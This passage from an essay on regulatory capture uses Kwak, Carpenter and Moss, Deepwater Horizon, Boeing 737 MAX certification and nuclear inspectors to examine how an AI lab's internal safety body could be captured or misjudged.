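Overseers and the people they oversee may also agree simply because both understand the subject. *Beyond regulatory capture* discusses industries such as nuclear power and civil aviation, where the public bears the risks but the knowledge needed to control them often exists only inside the industry. It argues that the idea of capture has limited people's understanding of the role expertise plays in governing such risks. Reiss treats the question of when a close relationship serves or undermines the public interest as an empirical one.

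Suppose the safety body reports that untrained people got past the model's safeguards and asks for a three-month delay, then changes its mind after the engineers explain that the testers used settings no outside user could reach. An overseer who had trained with the engineers would see at once that they were right. An outsider might insist on the delay for months because the explanation was too technical to follow. An observer looking for cultural capture would be more suspicious of the one who had trained with the engineers, despite their better judgement.

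But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Suppose, for example, that a lab's engineers overlook 10 out of every 100 dangerous flaws, and a reviewer then checks the model.

| Reviewer | Share of all flaws the reviewer misses | Share missed among the flaws that engineers overlooked | Flaws out of 100 that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with a different background | 10% | 10% | 1 |
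| Expert with the engineers' background | 10% | 60% | 6 |
| Less skilled outsider | 30% | 30% | 3 |

The two experts are equally skilled, but the one who thinks like the engineers lets through six times as many flaws. That expert also agrees with the engineers more often, about 92% of the time compared with 82%, so the lab would look better run. Even the less skilled outsider lets through half as many flaws as that expert, but would probably raise more false alarms.

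With these numbers, a reviewer who shares the engineers' background does better than the outsider only if that reviewer misses fewer than 30% of the flaws the engineers overlooked. So the case for shared expertise depends on a rate that a lab could estimate by planting known flaws in test models, recording which ones the engineers missed, and counting how many of those the safety body found. The lab wouldn't need to know whether friendship had swayed anyone. This also answers part of the objection, because an overlooked danger harms the public just as much whether the two groups missed it out of loyalty or because they read the same textbooks.

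### A lab that everyone wants to succeed

According to Kwak, cultural capture is more likely when overseers resemble the people they oversee and have many social connections with them, when the industry has high status and a public purpose that the overseers can share, and when the issues are so technical that it is hard to see who gains from each choice. A jointly owned AI lab would probably meet all of these conditions. Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture could well exist in the technology industry, because people see the industry as the future and its subject is technical. He also noted that technology companies often have organised opponents, as when telecom companies fought them over rules for internet traffic. Inside a lab, however, hardly anyone but the safety body would have the job of arguing for a delay.

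The influence could work without management doing anything. In a hypothetical case, the specialist who got help with dangerous biology from the lab's new model has worked near the engineers for two years, and one of them supervised her doctorate. The most admired researcher in the building thinks a quick fix to the safeguards will be enough. She joined the lab because she believed it was the best way to keep powerful AI out of worse hands, and a three-month delay would help whoever is in second place. All of this could lead her to describe the remaining risk as moderate, even though she reports every transcript accurately.

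The three-tier model's rewards for reporting bad news would do little here, because the overseer has hidden nothing. Limits on later jobs would not help either if she never wanted one. Kwak points out that an official who favours an industry for money would switch sides for a better offer, while one who shares its beliefs would not.

Whether this is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense depends on what management intended. Kwak told ProMarket that cultural capture is "not conspiratorial" and is partly a side effect of ordinary business, although firms could also exploit it deliberately. Seating the safety body among the engineers is attempted capture if a director does it because friends seldom block each other's releases, but not if the aim is to help them work faster. The report on the model could be equally lenient in either case, so the founders would be unwise to wait for proof of intent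 before taking precautions.

The same pressures could also push a safety body towards too much alarm. AI safety specialists have friendships and famous figures of their own, and a member who expected catastrophe might win respect among them by blocking a release that was safe enough. A strong professional identity protected the Dutch supervisors from sympathising with the firms they supervised, but it could make an AI evaluator too sympathetic to the views of other safety specialists.

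Identifying with their own body's purpose might protect evaluators at an AI lab less than it protected financial supervisors. Veltrop and de Haan's explanation relies on supervisors and the financial sector being rival groups with different values. At a lab founded to build AI safely, management could sincerely say that it shares the safety body's purpose. An evaluator who identified strongly with the cause of safe AI might then identify with the lab as well. Training and professional associations that included evaluators from outside the lab would give members peers whose approval did not depend on the project.

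Kwak's remedies include recruiting overseers from more varied backgrounds and appointing an official devil's advocate. In one experiment he cites, people acting as plaintiffs and defendants lost their bias towards their own side when researchers made them list the weaknesses in their case. A safety body could similarly write the best argument for delay before it hears from the engineers, and judge some of their arguments without knowing who wrote them. Kwak told ProMarket he had no examples of agencies successfully restructuring their decisions in this way.

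He also suggests outside review but doubts that criticism from academics would be enough. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan argued at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial innovation was making the system less stable. Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, criticised him strongly, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy. A lab sure of its purpose could respond the same way to a panel of outside experts on dangerous biology, unless the founding agreement obliged the member states to answer the panel's objections before voting on a release.

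## How can capture be proved, and how often is it misdiagnosed?

Kwak concedes that he can rarely prove cultural capture. Carpenter and Moss think that most claims about other kinds of capture rest on weak evidence too. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010, commentators on the left and the right blamed captured regulators, often because the regulators had a cosy relationship with industry before the disaster. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry. If a father and son argued bitterly a few days before the father was murdered, the police have reason to investigate the son, but a jury would need much more evidence to convict him.

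Carpenter and Moss trace the habit of inferring capture from a regulation's effects partly to Stigler, who wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. In 1992, for example, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they complied with it, and he presumed they liked how its cost kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have lasted because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public supported it.

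### Three things to show

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others can dispute and could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted, with intent, to bring this about, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

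A critic who can show only one or two of these should say so. Even the Civil Aeronautics Board is not a clearly proven case of capture. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulatory agencies, including the board, had generally used their discretion in favour of the firms they regulated. But Carpenter and Moss still think proof that the airlines' own efforts caused this is elusive.

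*The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, explains why each step of proving capture is difficult. Anyone can observe lobbying, but to observe its influence an investigator must know what the regulator would have done without it. The benefit to industry is also debatable. If firms persuade a regulator to weaken a rule so that it costs them billions of dollars instead of tens of billions, they are better off than they would have been without lobbying, but worse off than with no rule. The public may not have lost either, if the stricter rule would have cost far more than it was worth.

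To make the first step easier, Carpenter proposes in ProMarket to measure the public interest by what a statute set out to do, since elected politicians passed it and courts have upheld it where opponents challenged it. Judges already check whether agencies keep to their statutes, but finding a departure does not show what caused it. The benchmark also does not help if an industry wrote the statute.

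### Weak, strong and corrosive capture

Moss and Carpenter argue in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that only strong capture is a reason to abolish an agency, though critics of regulation have often treated capture in general as one. If a regulation has benefits *B*, harm from capture *C* and other costs *K*, capture is weak as long as *B* − *K* − *C* stays above some minimum that makes the regulation worth having, and strong once the total falls below it.

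Suppose the minimum is zero, the benefits are 100 and the costs are 60. If capture destroys 20 of the benefits, the public is still 20 better off with the regulation than without it, so capture is weak. If it destroys 50, the public is 10 worse off and capture is strong. The same loss of 20 would be strong capture if the regulation's net benefit had been only 10 before capture. Whether capture is strong therefore depends on the value of the regulation as well as on the industry's influence.

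Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture is rare. The studies in their book found limits on industry influence in every agency they examined. Courts can strike down badly reasoned decisions, agencies must publish draft rules for comment, and press coverage can make some favours politically damaging. But the book covers mostly American agencies subject to these checks. Few cases can meet the standard of proof, so studies would find little strong capture even if it were common. The view that strong capture is rare is therefore only a reasonable guess.

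Corrosive capture, in which firms get rules loosened or enforcement relaxed, complicates the idea that abolishing an agency cures strong capture. Carpenter and Moss give the example of federal banking regulators who, in the 1990s and early 2000s, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. Firms can also choose a legal form that puts them under the most lenient regulator. If an industry has made oversight too weak, abolishing the agency gives the industry more of what it wanted. Replacing the agency with a stronger one may be a better remedy.

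Whether capture of a lab's safety body is weak or strong depends on what the member states would do without the body. Suppose that a body friendly to management catches half of all dangerous flaws. That is a large improvement if the member states would otherwise have tested nothing. But if its reassurance stops them from hiring outside evaluators who would catch 80%, the body does harm.

### Drug approval without favours

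An industry may also benefit from a regulator it has not influenced. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter modelled a neutral regulator that decides whether to approve new products and learns from experience. As he explains in ProMarket (2021), such a regulator has more data about large, older firms, so it is less uncertain about their products. It can rationally treat them more favourably than newcomers, even if nobody designed the rules to protect them.

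Suppose, for example, that a regulator approves a drug once it thinks the chance of serious danger is below 5%. Before any trial, it puts that chance at 8% for a new drug from an established company, based on long experience, and at 20% for one from a company it has never dealt with. A safe drug always passes a trial, and a dangerous one passes a third of the time.

| Chance that the drug is dangerous | Established company | New company |
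|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 8% | 20% |
| After passing one trial | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| After passing two trials | Not needed | 2.7% |

The regulator applies the same 5% limit to the newcomer and the established company, yet the newcomer has to pay for twice as many trials. An observer who saw only the number of trials might conclude that the established company had bought protection.

Carpenter reports that in a later paper he and his colleagues found this model fitted the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, far better than Stigler's theory did. He adds that the companies with most to gain from the drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought hard against both. But the FDA could still be open to corrosive capture. Wallach writes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, that Carpenter is more sympathetic to the claim that the agency's reliance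 on drug company fees has led to hurried, lax reviews.

A safety body might learn in a similar way. After reviewing ten of the lab's models, it would know how carefully the engineers work and might reasonably ask for fewer tests of the eleventh. Its reviews would also get shorter if management had won it over. But a body that was learning should ask for more tests after an unpleasant surprise, or when a new model differs so much from earlier ones that experience is a poor guide. A captured body would have less reason to.

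### The regulator before the Gulf oil spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing, killed 11 workers and started a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, and it also leased sites to oil companies and collected the money they owed the government. Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, accepts that the agency looked like perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history, given the revelations of bribery, excessive gifts, drug use and sexual misconduct involving its staff and the industry.

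Much of that scandal concerned people who did not regulate drilling. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* describes a 2008 investigation of a programme that had roughly 50 employees and accepted payments in oil and gas instead of cash. Investigators accused 19 workers, nine of whom had received gifts from the industry. Two of those nine had also had sexual relationships with industry contacts. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports Carrigan's argument that these staff worked separately from the regulators, since the revenue unit was based in Colorado and most regulators were near the Gulf, particularly in Louisiana.

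But the separation did not fully protect the agency. Carpenter and Moss cite a May 2010 news report that an official inquiry had found drug use and fraternising at one of its offices in Louisiana.

Carrigan's alternative explanation is that elected politicians and the public wanted more oil. He counted the topics of congressional hearings at which the agency's staff testified. One hearing could cover several topics.

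| Topic | 1982–1995 | 1996–2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding oil and gas | 28 | 20 | 0 |
| Leasing | 25 | 14 | 4 |
| Environment | 41 | 13 | 8 |
| Regulation | 22 | 1 | 13 |
| Revenue | 24 | 20 | 1 |
| All hearings | 77 | 41 | 14 |

In the 14 years before the spill, only one hearing dealt substantially with regulation, and it mostly concerned drilling on land. Every law on offshore oil that Carrigan lists from those years encouraged exploration or aimed to raise more revenue. A 1995 law waived some payments on deep-water leases, although the technology to drill there safely did not yet exist. Public opinion had also changed. In 1990, Americans who told Gallup they put protecting the environment above economic growth outnumbered those who put growth first by nearly four to one. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President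 Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

This evidence makes it likely that the agency was doing roughly what Congress and successive presidents wanted. It does not show why they wanted it, and a count of hearings cannot show whether oil companies influenced the laws of 1995 and later. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) takes the opposite view, naming the industry's long exploitation of a weak agency as one factor in the disaster. The advocacy group also quotes the national commission on the spill, which called industry management failures the "clear root cause".

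The verdict also depends on the first requirement. The push to drill was in the public interest if that means what majorities repeatedly vote for. It may not have been if the public interest is judged by a full accounting of costs and benefits, because the policy underrated the risk of a huge spill.

Other well-known cases have similar problems. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found in the records that engineers worried about interference, manufacturers feared existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs wanted to keep their frequencies. Broadcasters were divided, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion.

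Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer examined mine safety, where enforcement tends to tighten after a highly publicised accident and then relax. They found that enforcement depended on which politicians were in charge as well as on the industry's influence. They describe lenient periods as pro-business government that voters had approved.

### An old worry and a disputed word

Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, disputes Huntington and Bernstein's implication that the reformers who built America's regulatory commissions failed to foresee capture. In Wallach's summary, Novak argues that the struggle between public and private interests was central to the creation of the commissions, and that fears about corruption are as old as the republic. Novak thinks capture theorists were wrong to treat choices that favoured industry as economic mistakes rather than political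 decisions.

Moss and Carpenter argue that because independent commissions reduced the corruption of legislatures and then became targets of influence themselves, capture is more like a chronic illness that has to be controlled than a disease that can be cured. The founders of a jointly owned lab could expect something similar. A stronger safety body would give management more reason to lobby the member states instead of the body itself, and a record of honest reviews would not show that management had stopped seeking influence.

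Novak also blames the theory for shortsighted deregulation. Wallach replies that cheaper flights, trucking and long-distance calls benefited the public, and that the idea of capture helped bring them about by persuading politicians in both parties, and even the heads of the commissions, to support reform. If Wallach is right, a theory with poor evidence still led to some good policy. But the benefits of removing airline price controls are weak evidence about whether a drilling or AI safety regulator needs less power.

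Richard Posner, a judge who wrote about economic theories of regulation in the 1970s, uses the word much more narrowly. In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014), he limits it to cases where firms subvert the agency regulating them, as if they had "made war on the regulatory agency and won". He excludes laws that a legislature passed to favour an industry. On that definition, the truck weight limits that Stigler studied would not count as capture, because state legislatures set them.

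Posner wonders whether to retire the term "capture". It suited agencies such as the Civil Aeronautics Board, which managed one industry and could act as its cartel. Many newer agencies regulate a subject such as pollution across many industries, and firms usually want them to do less. Moss and Carpenter agree that regulation has changed but keep the term, extending it to cover corrosive capture. Carpenter has since written in ProMarket that people apply it "too easily and too lazily", often because they dislike a decision, and asked whether to drop it.

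If the founding governments had deliberately given the safety body no power to stop a release, whether it counted as captured would depend on the definition. Posner would not call it captured, even if a company had lobbied for that design.

### What a strict standard misses

The three requirements miss some real capture. How much that matters depends on how common capture is and what people do with a diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 100 overseers are captured. One investigator accuses any overseer whose decisions suit the industry, while another makes an accusation only when all three requirements are met.

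| Evidence the investigator accepts | Captured overseers found, out of 10 | Honest overseers accused, out of 90 | Share of accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that suit the industry | 7 | 18 | 28% |
| All three requirements | 2 | 1 | 67% |

The first investigator finds most of the captured overseers, but nearly three in four accusations are false. The second makes far fewer false accusations but misses eight in ten captured overseers.

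Which of the two standards is right depends on how the finding will be used. If missing a case of capture is 20 times as bad as spending the effort on an independent second look, the second look is worthwhile whenever the chance of capture is above 5%, provided that it would reveal the problem. The first investigator's accusations easily justify a second look, even though most are wrong, just as the police in Carpenter and Moss's comparison can question the son without proof of murder. The accusations do not justify abolishing an agency or dismissing its staff, which would harm many honest overseers.

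Intent is probably the hardest requirement to document, because people who twist an official's judgement seldom write down that they are doing so. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of the industry's intent, not the official's, which makes proof somewhat easier at a jointly owned lab than at a private company. The member states would own the lab, so they could require management to keep records of its messages and its decisions on staff and computing power, and to let auditors read them.

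Wallach objects instead that the definition is exceptionally demanding, and he notes that even some contributors to the book do not follow it. Susan Webb Yackee, for example, studied how the US Department of Transportation wrote rules between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture from heavy business involvement and consistent influence, without giving an account of the public interest. Wallach points out that businesses might have got the same results because they had better arguments.

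Wallach criticises Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar on similar grounds. Cuéllar presents the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a victory over industry influence. But every former chief counsel of the agency opposed the attempt, and Wallach sees several honest reasons to doubt that the existing law suited tobacco. Cuéllar also finds it hard to imagine that the tobacco company Philip Morris wanted FDA regulation, although the company lobbied for it in the 2000s. Wallach suspects that the company hoped to keep out new competitors.

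Wallach concludes that the word "capture" works mainly as rhetoric, because it lets an accuser dismiss a policy's defenders as tools of special interests without showing why the policy is bad. Carpenter and Moss's definition has had some influence in government. According to the Tobin Project, which sponsored their book, a 2017 report by the US Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, drew mainly on their work. That suggests officials find the book useful, but not that they can use its standard to identify a captured agency.

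His criticism is strongest against people who use the word "capture" to settle a policy argument. It is a weaker reason to abandon the three requirements, since the contributors he faults most skipped the first one.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

One month after the Gulf spill began, the US government broke up the Minerals Management Service. The Secretary of the Interior, Ken Salazar, said that its three missions conflicted and that he had to divide them. The Regulatory Review reports that Carrigan thought this would do little to prevent another spill. The agency had already kept its regulators and revenue collectors apart, and official reports had documented that its offices had trouble sharing production data. Further separation could make that worse, and it would do nothing about the regulators' small share of the budget or the demand for more drilling.

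Carrigan did find that federal agencies with both regulatory and other duties perform worse on average, which partly supports Salazar's view. But the cause may be that several tasks are hard to coordinate, rather than that one corrupts another. In his later chapter, Carrigan concludes that the break-up changed little about how the staff worked. An early, dramatic reform can also use up the attention that a better one would need. Congress and the newspapers had meanwhile lost interest. The *New York Times* and *Washington Post* published over 200 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in May 2010, but coverage had fallen most of the way back by August.

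Carrigan sees one advantage in a merely symbolic reform because it avoided locking in policies that the public would soon stop supporting. But opinion returned to its old pattern without any evidence that deep-water drilling had become safer, so the delay helped only if the public's earlier view was right.

Even people who agree that an industry has too much influence can choose the wrong remedy. Laffont and fellow economist David Martimort argue that dividing oversight among several regulators makes secret deals harder, because each regulator has only part of the information and a firm must win over more of them. But if the problem is that regulators lack expertise, as in McCarty's model, dividing them could leave each one with fewer experts and more dependent on the industry.

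A lab's founders would face the same problem if its safety body kept recommending release on schedule. The table lists possible explanations for such a record, a suitable remedy for each, and what could go wrong if the founders assumed capture and replaced the body's members.

| Cause | Suitable remedy | Effect of replacing the members |
|---|---|---|
| Management rewards lenient findings | Take pay, reappointment and computing power out of management's control | The new members face the same rewards |
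| Too few staff or computers | A larger budget and guaranteed access | The body loses experience and remains short of resources |
| The body audits rules it helped write | Give the two jobs to different groups | The new members inherit the conflict |
| Testers miss what the engineers miss | Recruit from other backgrounds and plant known flaws | It helps only if the new members think differently |
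| The models are safe enough | None | The lab loses good evaluators and discourages others from applying |

Replacing the members is the most visible response, but it would rarely be the best one. It makes most sense when particular members have knowingly traded their judgement for favours, and the founders then need evidence about those members beyond a lenient record.

### Proving capture after one release

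In the three-month case, suppose the safety body reports its finding about dangerous biology but describes the remaining risk as moderate, and the lab releases the model on schedule. To prove capture, a critic would have to meet all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements.

The public interest is hard to establish even in this simple case. Suppose a three-month delay would cost the public €2 billion in lost benefits, and the model could help cause a disaster costing €10 trillion. If repairing the safeguards removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of that disaster, the delay is worth €10 billion and the lab should wait. If it removes a 1-in-10,000 chance, the delay is worth only €1 billion and the lab should release the model. No test can reliably distinguish these probabilities. Some people would also object to putting a price on deaths, while others would add the benefits of releasing before a less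 careful competitor.

The mandate could settle part of this dispute in advance, much as a statute does in Carpenter's proposal. If it said only that the lab must avoid unacceptable risks, both sides could claim to be following it. If it said that no model may be released while untrained people can get past its safeguards and obtain working instructions for a pathogen, a critic could compare a release decision with the rule. The rule might be too strict or too loose, but management could not reinterpret it just before a release.

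To meet the second requirement, the critic needs to show that the safety body changed course. The body oversees only one lab, so the critic can't compare firms as in the patent study, and each model the body reviews differs from the last. If approvals become more frequent, the body may have grown lenient or the engineers may have improved the safeguards.

If the safety body wrote dated recommendations before and after meeting the engineers, a critic could see what changed. An outside panel could also judge the same test results without knowing what the body had decided. If the panel would have delayed six of ten past releases and the body delayed two, the gap would need explaining. It would not prove capture, because the panel might be too cautious, especially if its members gain nothing from a release.

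To meet the third requirement, the critic needs evidence that management deliberately caused the change. Messages about the timing of the report, a sudden cut in computing power or a discussion of someone's reappointment would all help. The critic would still have to show that these things mattered more than the engineers' arguments.

Outsiders could easily misdiagnose capture, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, the lab's engineers explain over lunch that the testers used settings no outside user could reach, and the testers confirm this and change their report. Outsiders would see a private meeting followed by a reversal that favours the lab, so a government whose own companies compete with the lab might call it capture. In the second, management deliberately delays the computing power needed for the confirming tests, and the body truthfully reports that it could not confirm the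 result. Outsiders could miss this because nobody has changed their opinion or held a suspicious meeting, and management can blame a busy schedule.

The founders could not remove this uncertainty, but they could decide beforehand how much evidence each response requires. A private meeting followed by a reversal, or an unexplained delay in getting computing power, might justify sending the test logs to a second team before release. Removing a member of the safety body should require evidence on all three points.

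## What happens to inspectors who work inside the organisation they check?

A lab's safety body might make too few decisions for anyone to learn much from its record, but other embedded overseers have been at work for decades. Embedded overseers are inspectors or evaluators who work on the premises, or on the payroll, of the organisation they check. Aircraft makers, nuclear power stations, banks and nuclear weapons sites have all had them. The arrangements differ in who pays the overseers, who receives their findings and whether anyone acts on them. Evaluators placed in AI companies have a much shorter record.

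### Certifying aircraft from Boeing's payroll

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it has too few engineers to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has let qualified people in industry do part of the work. Since 2005 it has done this through Organization Designation Authorization, a programme under which a manufacturer runs its own unit of certifiers. The manufacturer pays and supervises them, and they decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of an aircraft meet the rules.

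The closest study of how this worked at Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under the older system, the FAA appointed certifiers individually and gave each a contact at the agency. Under the newer system, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 certifiers, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that certifiers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

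The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, or roughly one for every 62 Boeing certifiers. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing's certifiers knew things about MCAS that the FAA did not. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several certifiers knew of this test between 2015 and 2018, but none told the FAA because no rule specifically required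 it. In 2016 another certifier asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that MCAS met the requirements, made minor adjustments and never told the FAA about the concern.

Boeing surveyed its certifiers that November. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Elsewhere in its report, the committee makes the stronger claim that the 39% had experienced undue pressure. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told committee staff that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

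### Was it capture or an employer's pressure?

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, blamed the FAA's poor oversight on "regulatory capture". Their evidence can be tested against Carpenter and Moss's three requirements for proving capture.

The first requirement, a definition of the public interest that others can dispute, is easier to meet here than in most industries because the FAA's safety rules are detailed. But the rules do not settle what the public interest required. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with them, and the committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed the rules were inadequate. The clearest breach concerned a warning that was supposed to tell pilots when two sensors disagreed. The aircraft's certificate required the warning, but it did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft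 after finding this out. Boeing had not classed the warning as critical to safety.

There is some evidence for the second requirement, a shift in policy towards the industry. Delegation grew, and FAA managers overruled their own specialists about rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787. However, Congress had encouraged part of the shift with a 2012 law that told the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process. The FAA responded partly by expanding the delegation programme.

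The evidence of intent is strong, but it mostly shows that Boeing withheld information from the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". A certifier approved a plan to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. FAA engineers who relied on that description were misled, which does not by itself show that the agency was captured.

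The two decisions by FAA managers look more like capture. The committee concluded that the decisions had served Boeing's business interests, and one FAA employee complained that companies "just keep going up the chain" until they get the answer they want. That comment was made anonymously in a survey that only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered, and it does not show that Boeing's efforts caused either decision.

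An employer's ordinary power explains the certifiers' silence better than capture does. Several certifiers objected, which they would have had no reason to do if they had come to share Boeing's interests. Their colleagues explained the concerns away, and the matter went no further than Boeing. Replacing the certifiers, or banning them from later jobs, would have achieved little, since they already worked for the company.

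A tester on an AI lab's payroll could end up in the same position. Suppose she finds that a new model gives untrained people help with dangerous biology and wants a three-month delay, but the engineers persuade her manager that a quick fix is enough. She might record her disagreement in the lab's files, and the member states could still vote for release without knowing about it. A duty to send every unresolved objection directly to the member states would help more than a promise of independence.

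### What changed after the crashes

The FAA began investigating possible violations in Boeing's programme in June 2019 and again in March 2020. In a 2020 letter citing Bloomberg News, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure linked the investigations to undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA a say over whom a manufacturer appoints as a certifier, required it to assign advisers to the certifiers, and introduced civil penalties for interfering with certifiers' work. The act also ordered an expert review. According to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024), the review covered every company with authority to appoint certifiers for large passenger aircraft.

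The panel's report, which the FAA published in February 2024, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Some interviewees, including certifiers, doubted that Boeing's system for reporting safety problems would protect them from retaliation. Koenig (2024) reported that the panel also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers over safety.

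Boeing had reorganised the unit by then. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024), the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings they use when putting staff on unpaid leave. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that some employees told the panel they had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns. These are the workers' own accounts, and they may have missed out on raises for other reasons, but a certifier who suspects a link will be careful about raising concerns even if there is none.

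In September 2024 the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing. The basic arrangement has survived, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years, until mid-2028. That September the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against the company, partly because, the FAA alleged, a Boeing employee trying to keep to the delivery schedule had pressed a certifier to approve a 737 MAX that the certifier had found did not meet the standards. In the same month the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual aircraft, a task the agency had taken back after the crashes.

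### Inspectors with an independent salary

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own staff at power plants since the late 1970s. Each site normally has at least two of these resident inspectors, who have an office at the plant and can move around it freely. The plant's operator cannot set their pay or dismiss them. The NRC has long limited them to seven years at a site so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

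These protections did not prevent a near-disaster at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining of stainless steel to hold in the high-pressure coolant. There had been signs for years, such as rust that kept clogging the air filters, and the resident inspectors knew about some of them. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the NRC had not recognised what the signs meant, because its inspectors knew too little about this kind of corrosion and the agency asked fewer questions of a plant it considered a good performer.

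The NRC's headquarters had a second chance to find the hole. In 2001 it learned that nozzles in the lids of similar reactors were cracking, and its staff prepared an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year, but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The inspector general concluded that the agency had done this largely to reduce the cost to the plant's owner.

Once again the company had also misled its overseer. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, which ran the plant, admitted that employees had given the NRC false information about earlier inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million. But the inspector general's finding is more worrying for a jointly owned lab, because the NRC had good information about the general danger and the power to act, and it weighed the cost of a shutdown as though that were part of its job. Nobody had to offer the on-site inspectors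 anything for this to happen.

Bank examiners are in a similar position. Staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked for long periods in the offices of the largest banks, though the Federal Reserve paid them. In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Beim's internal report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One employee told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

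Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. The New York Fed later recruited specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to soften this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, after about seven months, and denied that her finding was the reason. A court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true.

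Beim's evidence came from interviews, with no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere, so it cannot show that working inside the banks caused the deference. If Segarra's account is accurate, the pressure came from her own managers. An overseer's managers may value good relations with the bank more than an examiner working inside it does, because the managers have to handle complaints from its executives.

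### An overseer that has to ask for access

The nuclear weapons sites of the US Department of Energy resemble a government-owned AI lab more closely than banks or power stations do. The department owns them, contractors run them, and much of the work is secret. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee safety there. The board has up to five members and a small technical staff, some of whom work full time at the largest sites. It cannot issue orders, and its main power is to send the energy secretary recommendations, which the secretary must publicly accept or reject.

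An adviser like this depends on access. In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which required contractors to communicate with the board through the department, let officials withhold documents about decisions they had not yet made, and put some less hazardous facilities outside the board's remit. The order also treated the "public" whose safety concerned the board as people beyond a site's boundary, which left out the workers.

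The department said the order clarified roles. The board objected that it conflicted with the 1988 law and held public hearings. In December 2019 Congress strengthened the board's legal right of access, and the department revised the order the following year.

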